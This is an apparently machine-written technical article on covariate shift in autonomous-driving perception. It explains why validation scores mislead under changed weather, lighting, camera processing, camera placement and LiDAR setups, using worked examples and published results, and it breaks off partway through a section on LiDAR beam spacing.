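# Covariate shift in autonomous driving perception: why validation scores do not predict performance on the road

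## What covariate shift means for a system that sees the road

Covariate shift is a change in a statistical model's input variables, or covariates, between training and use, while the correct output for any given input stays the same. In automated driving, the model is the perception system, the software that turns camera images and laser scans into a description of where other vehicles and people are and which surface the car can drive on. Engineers train it on recordings from particular streets, seasons and sensors, and the vehicle then drives on other streets and in other weather. A system trained mostly on clear-weather recordings may fail to detect a pedestrian in fog, even though the correct output is still "pedestrian".

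Developers usually judge a driving perception system by its score on a validation set, which is labelled data from the same collection as the training data but not used for training. The score is a fair guide to how the system will perform on roads that resemble those in the collection, but it can be badly wrong for other roads.

### Inputs, outputs and scores

A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels several times a second. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and each scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points with a return strength for each. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains recordings from two small electric cars driven through Boston and Singapore. The cars carried six cameras taking 12 images a second, five radars, and a LiDAR that spun 20 times a second and returned up to 1.4 million points a second. Images are rich in edges and colour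 but give depth only indirectly. The LiDAR on these cars measured distance to within about 2 cm, but its points are sparse and its range was only some 70 m.

The most common output is a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a width, length and height, a heading, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence value. Segmentation networks instead assign a class to every pixel or LiDAR point, and mapping networks trace lane lines, kerbs and crossings around the vehicle.

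To score a detector, an evaluator matches its boxes against boxes that human annotators drew. At a lower confidence threshold, the detector reports more real objects but also more false alarms, so each class has a curve of precision (the share of reported objects that are real) against recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports). Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. The miss rate is one minus recall at the threshold the vehicle uses.

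All of these numbers depend on what counts as a match. The traditional test is overlap: the volume that the two boxes share, divided by the volume that they cover together. The Waymo Open Dataset, another large public collection, requires an overlap of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022). Caesar and colleagues dropped overlap because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight error in position leaves no overlap at all. They match on the distance between box centres on the ground, at four thresholds, and average over everything:

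$$\text{mAP}=\frac{1}{|C|\,|D|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{d\in D}\text{AP}_{c,d}$$

Here C is the set of ten object classes and D is the set of distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. An mAP from nuScenes and an mAP from Waymo are therefore different quantities, so a drop from one to the other does not measure shift.

Averaging across classes also hides large drops in a single class. With ten classes, a 20-point fall in pedestrian AP lowers mAP by only 2 points. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that nuScenes does not score labelled objects that returned no LiDAR or radar point. A pedestrian whom bad weather hides from both sensors therefore counts as neither found nor missed, so the benchmark can understate misses in the conditions where they matter most.

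### Risk under two distributions

Risk is the expected loss of a model under a given distribution. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, f for the model and ℓ for a loss that measures how bad an output is. Then

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The subscript matters, because a model has no risk as such, only a risk under some P. For the pedestrian miss rate, each draw from P is a pedestrian together with the sensor data around them, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. (mAP does not split up this way, since a false alarm in one image lowers the precision at which a detection in another image counts. The algebra holds for miss rate and only loosely for mAP.)

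The training distribution is the one from which developers collected and selected their data, and selection can shape it as much as driving does. Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand, favouring busy junctions, rare classes and awkward manoeuvres. Rain appears in 19.4% of the labelled frames and night in 11.6%, but because the scenes were hand-picked, these figures do not measure how common rain and night are in Boston or Singapore. The deployment distribution is whatever the vehicle meets in use. A validation score estimates risk under the training distribution, but people outside the car are exposed to the risk under the deployment distribution.

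Any joint distribution factors into P(X), which says how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which says what the correct label is once the input is known. Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between training and deployment while P(Y|X) does not. Let r(x) be the expected loss at one particular input. It depends only on the model and on P(Y|X), so under covariate shift it stays put, and

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)=\int r(x)\,\big[P_{\text{deploy}}(x)-P_{\text{train}}(x)\big]\,dx$$

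Performance drops only because the vehicle spends more of its time on inputs where the model was already weak. A shift towards easy inputs would improve the score, and a model that was equally good on all inputs would score the same after any shift.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 30% in fog. In the validation data, 1% of the pedestrians appear in fog, so the overall miss rate is

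0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%.

On the road where the vehicle works, 20% of the pedestrians appear in fog:

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.6%.

The miss rate has more than tripled, although the model's parameters have not changed. The increase of 5.32 percentage points is the increase in the share of fog (19 points) times the difference in miss rate between the two conditions (28 points). At the validation miss rate, the system would miss 228 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 30 in fog. On the road it misses 760, including 600 in fog.

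The shares are of pedestrians, not hours of driving. If people stay indoors when it is foggy, a road with fog a fifth of the time has fewer than a fifth of its pedestrians in fog. The 30% also applies only if fog on the road resembles fog in the validation set. Thicker fog would be a further shift within the slice (a subset of the data that meets some condition, here "pedestrians in fog"). The 30% is also imprecise when fog is rare. A validation set of 10,000 pedestrians has only 100 in fog, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 9 points either way, even if all 100 are independent. If the collected data had contained no fog, the validation score would have been 2% and could not have revealed the problem.

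### Where the term comes from

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of his paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind cases such as sample surveys, where the people sampled differ from the population in their measured characteristics. In a comment for Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), he recalled a professor asking at a workshop why it had that name, and concluded that he had failed to convey that context through the name.

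He showed mathematically that if the model is too simple to express the true relation between input and label, then with enough data the best fit comes from weighting each training example by the ratio of its density in the target population to its density in the sample. If the model can express the true relation, ordinary unweighted fitting is already optimal in the limit of infinite data. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*, part of a statistics course at Columbia University. At every input x, the true parameters minimise the expected negative log-likelihood, because any other choice adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions), which is never negative. The true parameters therefore also minimise the average over any distribution of x.

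This result concerns the limit of unlimited data, so it does not show that covariate shift is harmless for a large neural network trained on limited data. A few dozen examples of pedestrians in fog do little to determine how a detector behaves in fog, however many parameters it has. In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Masashi Sugiyama notes that very flexible models have high variance, so developers must still choose among models of different complexity, and the usual error estimates that guide this choice can be heavily biased under covariate shift.

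The term has a separate use in imitation learning. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving policy that copies human drivers but makes small errors, which lead it into states that the human demonstrations did not contain. In perception, the unfamiliar input comes from outside, through weather, place or hardware, and would occur even if the vehicle steered perfectly.

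### Other things that can change

Covariate shift has several neighbours, and a drop in performance on a new road may come from any of them.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, P(X) | The correct label for a given input | A detector that learned from daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | How often each class occurs, P(Y) | What each class looks like | A system moves to a city with far more cyclists, who look like the cyclists in training |
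| Concept shift | The correct label for a given input | How often each input occurs | A new labelling rule counts riders of electric scooters as cyclists instead of pedestrians |
| New object class | The set of classes itself | The appearance of the old classes | Delivery robots appear on pavements, and the detector has no class for them |

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) gives the first three definitions in symbols, using day images as the training data and night images as the deployment data.

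Label shift is the easiest to confuse with covariate shift, since a change in the classes on the road also changes the images. Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), shows the difference. An upright shape at 80 m that could be a person or a post is more likely to be a person in a district full of pedestrians, so a change in P(Y) changes the correct P(Y|X) for the same image. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same by definition. The two shifts therefore have different remedies. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, points out that known label shift is simple to correct in a model built from P(X|Y) and P(Y), because one can replace the old class frequencies with the new ones.

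Papers do not always distinguish new classes from changes in how often existing classes appear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates label shift with a new class entering the data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that work across different kinds of data, groups changes in class frequency with changes in the set of classes. It seems better to separate the two, because a developer can correct for cyclists being more common, but no correction to the class frequencies will make a detector report a class for which it has no output.

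These shifts often occur together on real drives. Night darkens the image, and it also leaves fewer people outside schools and more outside bars. The same survey adds contextual shift, a change in scene layout, object size, crowding and occlusion, and stresses that the kinds of shift interact. As a result, a method that makes day and night features look alike without regard to class can make a detector worse when the mix of classes also differs between day and night.

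### Where the definition strains

Dense fog can violate the covariate shift assumption that P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. The assumption is reasonable in light fog, where a pedestrian is faint but present in the pixels. In dense fog, a street with a pedestrian and the same street without one can produce practically the same grey image. The probability that a pedestrian is present then depends on how often people stand in that sort of place. Because this frequency varies between roads, P(Y|X) changes as well.

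Defining the correct label as whatever an annotator can see in the image would preserve the definition of covariate shift, but a detector would then count as correct when it reports an empty road in front of a person whom the annotator can't see. Some datasets therefore include evidence from outside the image. *ACDC* (2021), which contains 4,006 road images divided equally between fog, night, rain and snow, pairs each image with one of the same scene in normal conditions and adds a mask that marks the regions whose content is uncertain. In nuScenes, the evidence for a label can come from another sensor, because annotators boxed an object if at least one LiDAR or radar point touched it.

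The 30% miss rate in the example could include two kinds of miss. Some pedestrians are visible in the image but the detector fails to recognise them, and more foggy training data should help with those. Others are not visible in the image at all, so more training on images will not help, and the vehicle needs another sensor or a lower speed. Treating the input as everything the vehicle senses, including radar, makes the covariate-shift assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it.

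Changing a sensor can change what its data mean. Storkey describes an underlying scene that nobody observes directly and a measurement process that turns it into data. He calls a change in that process domain shift. His examples include a camera's gamma setting, which maps light to pixel values. Two cameras with different settings may produce the same pixel values from differently lit scenes, so the correct label for a given input may also differ. For most driving images the label stays the same (a car is still labelled a car at either setting), and engineers generally treat a new camera as covariate shift without much harm. Doing the same for LiDAR return strength is riskier if two LiDAR models report it on different scales.

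In the same volume, Shai Ben-David raises the more basic objection that the covariate-shift assumption is "practically vacuous" without some restriction on how labels can depend on inputs. Training and deployment data almost never share an exact input, so one could see only one label in training and only the other in deployment and still maintain that a single fixed rule had produced both. No two camera frames are identical, so the data cannot refute the assumption frame by frame. I think this is right, and it means the assumption is useful only if we also assume that inputs which differ only in irrelevant respects, such as brightness or the colour of the road surface, share a label. Engineers know from general knowledge that this is true of pedestrians, but a detector has to learn it from examples and may have been able to fit its training data without doing so.

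### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, including kinds of road, weather, light and speed. Safety claims hold only within those conditions. A vehicle inside its ODD can still encounter covariate shift, because the training distribution depends on what the recordings happened to contain, which may not match the conditions the ODD specifies.

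Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so staying within the ODD protects the vehicle from it. Staying within the ODD does not protect against two other failures. The model may not have learned a rare European sign because it appears in only a few training images. It may also fail to recognise a sign that had enough images, because the developers tuned training for the best overall score and this left a gap in what the model learned.

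They also list causes of covariate shift, several of which can occur within the ODD. For example, a camera may start to blur, a sensor mounting may wear and vibrate, or the collected data may under-represent situations that were too expensive or dangerous to record. Other causes take the car outside the ODD, as when rain exceeds the maximum the designers anticipated, or when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

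An ODD usually lists the conditions the system may face, but not how often it will face them. If the ODD permits fog, then the validation set with 1% of its pedestrians in fog and the road with 20% both comply with it. The detector's miss rate rises from 2.28% on the validation set to 7.6% on the road, even though the vehicle stays within its approved conditions.

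## How camera images come to differ from the training images

Light from the sun or a headlamp reflects off the scene and passes through the air, a windscreen and a lens before it reaches the sensor. A processor then turns the sensor's readings into the pixels that the network receives. A change at any of these stages changes the input, usually without changing the correct label. But most published tests compare one whole set of images with another, so several stages change at once and the evaluator has to work out which of them caused the drop in performance.

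### Clear-day detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 images from American roads. They tested the detectors on 3,563 other clear daytime BDD100K images and then, without adaptation, on the Swiss fog, rain, snow and night images of ACDC. Three detectors were from the fast YOLO family, and the others were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer. All five were trained to detect cars, buses, trucks and people, and a predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was at least 0.5.

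The table gives the relative drop in average precision from the clear-day test, as a range over the five detectors. A drop of 50% means that the score is half the clear-day score. The formula records any improvement as zero.

| Condition | Test images | All classes | Car | Bus | Truck | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 0–11% | 0% | 0–12% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 6–15% | 51–68% | 2–39% | 21–27% |
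| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 45–66% | 24–40% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 22–34% | 77–88% | 73–91% | 35–49% |

YOLO11m scored best on clear days, with an mAP of 68.2, but its mAP fell to 31.7 at night. At the confidence threshold used for scoring, the share of people it missed rose from 45% to 64%.

The night average depends heavily on a few large vehicles. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and each class has equal weight in the mean. All three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks. Leaving out buses and trucks shrinks YOLO11m's night drop from 54% to 27%, which is still a serious loss and is much better supported. In fog, every detector lost about a tenth of its precision on people, but its score for buses improved on a sample of 23, which brought the overall drop close to zero.

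Mahin and colleagues trained each detector from a single random seed, so small differences between detectors may be noise. The drop in performance at night is too large and too consistent across architectures to be noise.

### How much of the drop is weather

BDD100K and ACDC differ in much more than weather, so Mahin and colleagues' design can't isolate degradation "caused solely by environmental domain shift", as they say it does. BDD100K was recorded in the United States and ACDC in Switzerland, where the vehicles, signs and street layouts are different. *ACDC* reports that the footage came from a GoPro camera, that only the stretches with intense weather were kept, and that images were picked by hand for complex and varied scenes. Annotators could also consult the video and a paired clear-weather picture, so they could label objects that nobody could make out in the image itself. If the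 bounding boxes were drawn this way, some of the "misses" are objects that were not visible. The number of rain images also doesn't match, with 1,000 listed in *ACDC* and 1,661 in the detector study.

A missing measurement would separate these effects. Write m for a detector's score on a set of images. Then

$$m_{\text{BDD clear}}-m_{\text{ACDC night}}=\big[m_{\text{BDD clear}}-m_{\text{ACDC clear}}\big]+\big[m_{\text{ACDC clear}}-m_{\text{ACDC night}}\big]$$

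The first bracketed term includes the effects of changing the country, camera and labels, and the second is closer to the effect of darkness. The detector study reports only their sum. ACDC includes clear images of the same routes, so anyone who has labels for those images can measure the two terms separately.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, had such labels, and their results suggest that the fog figure in particular is misleading. They fine-tuned a detector on every ACDC condition, including clear weather, and repeated the training five times. Average precision was 53.0 in fog, 47.0 in snow, 36.1 in rain, 32.3 in clear weather and 25.6 at night. Since the detector had trained on all of these conditions, unfamiliarity can't explain why it scored more than 20 points higher in fog than in clear weather. The most likely reason is that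 the foggy images contain easier objects, such as larger and closer ones. A near-zero drop from BDD100K to ACDC fog may therefore combine a real loss from fog with an offsetting gain from easier objects.

The confounding probably exaggerates how much performance is lost to darkness. *ACDC* reports results for one segmentation network, scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true pixels averaged over classes. When trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear daytime images mostly from German cities, the network scored 25.0 on ACDC's night images. It scored 59.2 when trained on ACDC's night images and 46.0 when trained on ACDC's *rain* images, all taken by day. So training on 400 daytime images with the same country, camera model and annotators as the test images recovered 21 of the 34 points between the Cityscapes and night-trained scores. Part of that gain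 may be preparation for poor light, since rainy images are also duller than Cityscapes images, but the whole 34 points still can't be attributed to darkness.

Moving from BDD100K to ACDC changes both the mix of classes (trucks are 5% of the labelled objects on clear American days and under 1% on Swiss nights) and the images of each class, so it involves both label shift and covariate shift. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) treats a change of dataset as mainly label shift and a change of weather as mainly covariate shift, which is too simple for a comparison like this one.

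### Scene and light

The scene itself changes with country and season, which can bring unfamiliar vans, foreign road markings, winter coats and snow on the ground. *ACDC* trained a separate segmentation network for each condition and found that the scores for road and pavement were lowest in snow, which it attributes to the two surfaces looking alike under snow cover. Its snow category includes both falling snow, which obscures the view, and lying snow, which changes the scene.

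In the dark, less light reaches the sensor, so the image is noisier. Photons arrive at random, and the count at a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N. That is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Headlamps add glare, and they light the road near the car but leave buildings, trees and people beyond the beam dark. A low sun can push part of the sensor to its maximum reading, and once two different surfaces both record the maximum, no later processing can tell them apart.

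The comparison that best isolates the effect of night uses images from a single dataset, ACDC. Shapiro and colleagues fine-tuned a segmentation network on clear ACDC images and measured an mIoU of 78.6 in clear weather and 57.8 at night, averaged over ten runs. Both sets of images were taken in the same country with the same camera, mounted in front of the windscreen (for fog, rain and snow it was behind the glass). Adding real images of every adverse condition to the training set, including a few hundred taken at night, raised the night score to 62.1 and barely changed the clear score, closing about 4 points of the 20.8-point gap. More night data might close more of it, but not the part caused by objects that don't show up in the dark images.

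Tests within a single collection avoid the change of country and camera. Xu built five training sets from BDD100K, ranging from all daytime to half night, for testing on night images from the same collection. Each set has 40,000 images, so the amount of data does not affect the comparison. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) compares a detector trained on 36,728 day images with one trained on 27,971 night images, so both the lighting and the amount of data differ. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) uses 27,971 day images and 27,971 night images. In all three, scene content still varies between day and night, because different people and vehicles are out after dark.

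*DarkDriving* (2026) goes further by holding the scene fixed in 9,538 precisely aligned pairs of day and night images. To achieve this alignment, its authors recorded in a closed test field with little traffic, and they labelled only cars. The dataset can therefore isolate the effect of light on detecting cars, but not on detecting a pedestrian at an unlit crossing.

Testing a detector on different object classes in two conditions can reverse the comparison between them. In *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, a LiDAR detector scored 81.6 at night and 79.4 by day on a composite detection score. *WorkIng* warns against comparing the two scores because the night test leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians, which were too rare after dark.

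### Fog, rain, snow and dust

Fog does two things to a camera image. It weakens the light coming from each object, and it adds light of its own that has scattered off the droplets. The standard description is Koschmieder's model, which, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers used to render artificial fog onto Cityscapes images:

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

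I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β is how much light the fog removes per metre. t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera.

Take a pedestrian and the wall just behind them, at practically the same distance. The fog's own light A(1 − t) is the same for both, so it cancels when one subtracts:

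$$I_{\text{person}}-I_{\text{wall}}=(J_{\text{person}}-J_{\text{wall}})\,e^{-\beta d}$$

The contrast between them shrinks by the factor t. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is (ln 20)/β, or about 3/β. For β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 m, and the remaining contrast is e⁻¹ (37%) at 50 m and e⁻² (14%) at 100 m.

A more distant pedestrian also appears smaller in the image. In the following example, the person is 1.7 m tall, the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the person and the wall differ by 40 grey levels (out of 255) in clear air.

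| Distance | Contrast that survives | Remaining difference | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 61% | 24 levels | 68 pixels |
| 50 m | 37% | 15 levels | 34 pixels |
| 100 m | 14% | 5 levels | 17 pixels |
| 150 m | 5% | 2 levels | 11 pixels |

Between 25 m and 100 m, the person's image loses more than three quarters of its remaining contrast and fifteen sixteenths of its area, which is why a detector misses distant objects first. Software could restore the contrast in an image without noise or rounding, but stretching 5 levels to 40 also multiplies the sensor noise by eight. At 150 m, the person's contrast is about as large as the rounding and noise in an ordinary image.

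Results in *ACDC* fit this account. Networks trained and tested on fog alone scored 68.7 overall, close to the 70.5 for snow. But the score for people was 53.5 in fog and 78.2 in snow, and the scores for riders and bicycles were also lowest in fog. *ACDC* attributes this to reduced contrast combined with the low resolution of small, distant objects. The foggy and snowy images show different streets, so the gap in the person score is not due to fog alone.

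The equation assumes that fog has the same density everywhere and that its glow is uniform. Real fog comes in banks, and at night its glow comes from headlamps and street lights. The artificial versions also stop at moderate densities. *Robust Onion* (2026) lists the levels in Foggy Cityscapes as β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, so its densest fog is the 150 m case above. When visibility is 50 m, β is 0.06 and a pedestrian at 50 m keeps 5% of their contrast instead of 37%. (Fog also weakens LiDAR, by a different mechanism.)

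Rain adds streaks and spray to the air, and the wet road reflects brake lights and shopfronts. Diet and colleagues compared the effects of simulated rain and fog on images that each showed a single object cut out of BDD100K. Heavy rain harmed classification more than localization, and heavy fog did the reverse. Because the object and the camera stay the same, the comparison avoids the confounding described above. But it is less realistic, because the simulated rain on a cut-out includes no wet road or spray. Detection researchers had artificially degraded clear images before this. Claudio Michaelis and colleagues published a benchmark of corrupted images in 2019, and Mahin and colleagues cite it for the large performance losses it recorded.

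Dust and sand reduce the contrast of distant objects more than near ones, much as fog does, and usually add a brown or yellow tint. Real images of these conditions are scarce. *Robust Onion* describes DAWN as a set of 926 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* mentions an even smaller test set of 101 real foggy images. With so few images, a test can detect a collapse in performance but can't measure a moderate loss for one class.

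### Windscreen and lens

A water drop or patch of dirt on the glass blurs the same part of the frame at every distance, so it can hide a pedestrian only 10 m away. The blur stays in place from one frame to the next until the drop slides or a wiper clears the glass. This helps distinguish it from fog, which obscures distant objects more than near ones.

*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey about fixed cameras at railways, describes ice and snow that build up on the lens until they temporarily block the camera's view, and condensation that forms on the lens in fog. These affect the image from a car's camera in the same way, though how often they occur will differ because some car cameras have wipers and washers.

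BDD100K and ACDC don't label their images by dirt on the lens or the position of the sun, so an evaluator can't use their scores to measure the loss from either cause, though the scores may include such losses. ACDC's camera was behind the windscreen in rain, and its rain images may show water on the glass as well as rain in the air. If so, water on the windscreen caused part of the rain losses in the table above, and a vehicle with cameras outside the windscreen would face a different mixture of effects.

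### Sensor and image processing

The sensor measures light through a mosaic of colour filters, and an image signal processor converts those measurements into an ordinary picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the usual steps: filling in the missing colours, white balance, colour correction, tone mapping, noise removal, sharpening and gamma correction. Each step passes its errors to the next, and some steps discard information. Manufacturers usually tune these steps so that the pictures look good to people.

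*RawVLA* (2026), a study of robot arms, defines several of these changes precisely enough to reuse for cars. A change in exposure multiplies the sensor signal, and bright areas then hit the sensor's limit. Noise has one part that grows with the signal and another that the electronics add regardless. Lower bit depth rounds the signal more coarsely. Its formula for tone mapping, which redistributes contrast between dark and bright areas, is

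$$L'=\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}\tau+c\,(\operatorname{logit}L-\operatorname{logit}\tau)\big)$$

Here L is brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, τ is a fixed pivot, and c sets the contrast. The function logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ is its inverse. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a pedestrian at night has brightness 0.10 against a background of 0.05. With c = 0.7, these become 0.177 and 0.113, a difference of 0.064. With c = 1.5, they become 0.036 and 0.012, a difference of 0.024. A new setting that makes daytime images crisper can therefore remove more than half of the brightness difference between a dark pedestrian and the background, even though the street, lens and sensor haven't changed.

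Many recording systems compress images as the last step, which saves space by discarding fine detail that people rarely notice. This can include the detail that makes up a distant pedestrian. A developer who trains a network on compressed recordings and then runs it on live, uncompressed images also introduces a shift, even though the live images are better.

*POS-ISP* (2026) gives evidence that processing affects detection. It reports that on a benchmark of real low-light images, detection was worse on the camera's own processed pictures than on the raw sensor data. The paper compares kinds of processing and does not measure how much worse a driving detector performs when the processing changes after training. Developers who store raw data can measure this separately from other changes by running the same recordings through the old and new settings. This test is worth running before each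 software update, since an update can change the images of a whole fleet on the same day.

### Camera position and focal length

Moving a camera changes where objects appear in the image, and a detector that estimates distance relies on their position. On a flat road, the point where a car's tyres touch the ground appears f·h/d pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, h is the height of the camera and d is the distance to the car. With f = 1,000 and the camera at 1.6 m, a car 20 m away touches the road 80 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is lowered to 1.1 m, that drops to 55 pixels. A detector that had learned the rule for 1.6 m would then estimate the distance as 1,600/55, or about 29 m.

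Changing the focal length has a similar effect because it changes how large objects appear in the image. With a 25% longer focal length, a car at 40 m appears as large as a car at 32 m did with the original lens.

When a camera's position or focal length changes, the same image can correspond to a different distance. For a 3D detector, such a change therefore counts as covariate shift only if the input includes the camera's position and focal length. Many 3D detectors receive these parameters, but if a detector was trained on a single arrangement of cameras, its training data contains only one set of values for them.

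In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) measured how much a change in camera placement can degrade detection. They used a driving simulator to record the same scenes simultaneously with two sets of six cameras, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a small car. The small car's cameras were 50 cm lower and closer together, by 90 cm from front to rear and 20 cm from side to side. Lenses, traffic, weather and labels were the same for both sets. They trained six detectors on the images from each set, using 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation.

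Detectors trained on one vehicle's cameras and tested on the other's lost 19.6 mAP points on average. The two versions of BEVFormer, which gathers image features onto a fixed grid of positions around the car, lost 7.2 points on average. StreamPETR, which carries object estimates forward from frame to frame, lost 37.3. On the small car's images, StreamPETR scored 17.3 when trained on the SUV's images and 52.7 when trained on the small car's. The boxes that SUV-trained detectors still matched on the small car's images were on average 0.34 m further from their correct positions.

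The losses were about equal in both directions, so they cannot be explained by one viewpoint being worse. The SUV's view is only 3.4 points better, because objects block one another more often in a lower camera's view. Embacher and colleagues conclude that the detectors had overfitted to their training cameras. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that plan the drive directly from images. It traces most of the loss to the network's encoding of 3D positions, which takes unfamiliar values when the camera moves.

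Embacher and colleagues point out that no public real-world dataset records the same scenes with two complete sets of cameras at different heights, so comparisons between real vehicles also involve different streets. The loss on real cars could be larger or smaller than in simulation, but the ranking of causes within the experiment is secure because only the cameras changed.

A company that installs someone else's network may not be able to find out how its camera arrangement differs from the one used in training. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which fits published driving models to real vehicles, reports that the camera arrangement used to train one of them is not public, so it assumes the arrangement of a related dataset.

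### An inventory of causes

The table below can be filled in for a particular vehicle and route, and its last column uses BDD100K as an example. The image counts come from *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026). BDD100K labels each image with one weather value and no severity, so its labels don't distinguish thin mist from fog that limits visibility to 50 m. Its validation set of 10,000 images has 5 foggy images by day and 7 at night, too few to estimate a miss rate in fog.

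Frequency here again means the share of people and vehicles met in each condition, not hours of driving. Weather-station records can help estimate it, but *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah, 2026) notes that they miss local fog banks, short dust plumes and roads that stay wet or snowy after the weather has cleared. A network that recognises weather in the car's own images can detect some of these conditions, but it needs checking on images from the route because such networks also do poorly on unfamiliar scenes.

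Combinations of adverse conditions should be scored separately. Each ACDC recording covers only one adverse condition, so none of the dataset's scores measures performance in rain at night, when headlights reflect off the wet road and drops on the glass scatter the glare.

| Cause | How often it occurs: what to count | How it shows in the image | Whether the training data contain it: BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
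| New country or season | People and vehicles met outside the recorded places and months | Unfamiliar vehicles, signs, clothing and road surfaces | American roads only |
| Night | People and vehicles met after dark, on lit and unlit roads | Noise, motion blur, headlamp glare, dark objects | 22,884 clear-night images |
| Low sun | Driving towards a sun near the horizon | Saturated patches, long shadows | No label |
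| Fog | People and vehicles met in fog, by visibility | Contrast that fades with distance | 48 images by day, 67 at night |
| Rain | People and vehicles met in rain or on wet roads | Streaks, spray, reflections | 2,522 by day, 2,208 at night |
| Snow | Falling and lying snow separately | Flakes; road and pavement that look alike | 2,862 by day, 2,249 at night |
| Dust or sand | Storms, building sites, unpaved roads | Tinted haze | No category |
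| Dirt, drops or ice on the glass | Cleaning records and inspections of the cameras | Blur or blockage at a fixed place in the frame | No label |
| Exposure, processing or compression | Every change of sensor, setting or software | Altered brightness, contrast, noise or detail in all images | Compare recording settings with the vehicle's |
| Camera position or focal length | Each vehicle model, and each repair or replacement | Objects higher, lower, larger or smaller than before | Compare camera calibration with the vehicle's |

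## How LiDAR point clouds come to differ from the training data

A LiDAR supplies its own light, so the darkness that caused the largest losses for the camera detectors above hardly affects it. But the points that represent a pedestrian depend on the number of laser beams, their angles and the sensor's height, so vehicles with different LiDAR setups record different point clouds of the same street.

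*Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2022) distinguishes this sensor shift from appearance shift (such as larger cars or fog) and scene shift (a different mix of places and objects). Moving to a new city with a new vehicle usually causes all three at once.

### From laser pulse to point cloud

Each pulse of near-infrared light travels to the object and back, so the distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay of the echo. The echo from an object 40 m away arrives after 267 nanoseconds.

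The sensor also records how strong the echo was, usually as a number from 0 to 255. For a matt surface, the optical model in Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, gives the received power as

$$P\;\propto\;\frac{\rho}{d^2}\,e^{-2\beta d}$$

Here ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, and β is the amount of light the air removes per metre, as in the camera fog equation. In clear air β is close to zero. One pulse can produce several echoes, for example from fog and then from a wall, and some sensors report both the strongest echo and the last one.

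Most LiDARs in public driving datasets stack 32 or 64 lasers at different vertical angles and spin them. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 40 m spans 2 arctan(0.85/40), or about 2.4 degrees. Beams 0.4 degrees apart cross that person about six times, while beams 1.33 degrees apart cross once or twice, depending on where they fall. At 80 m, the count drops to about three for the 0.4-degree spacing and at most one for the 1.33-degree spacing.

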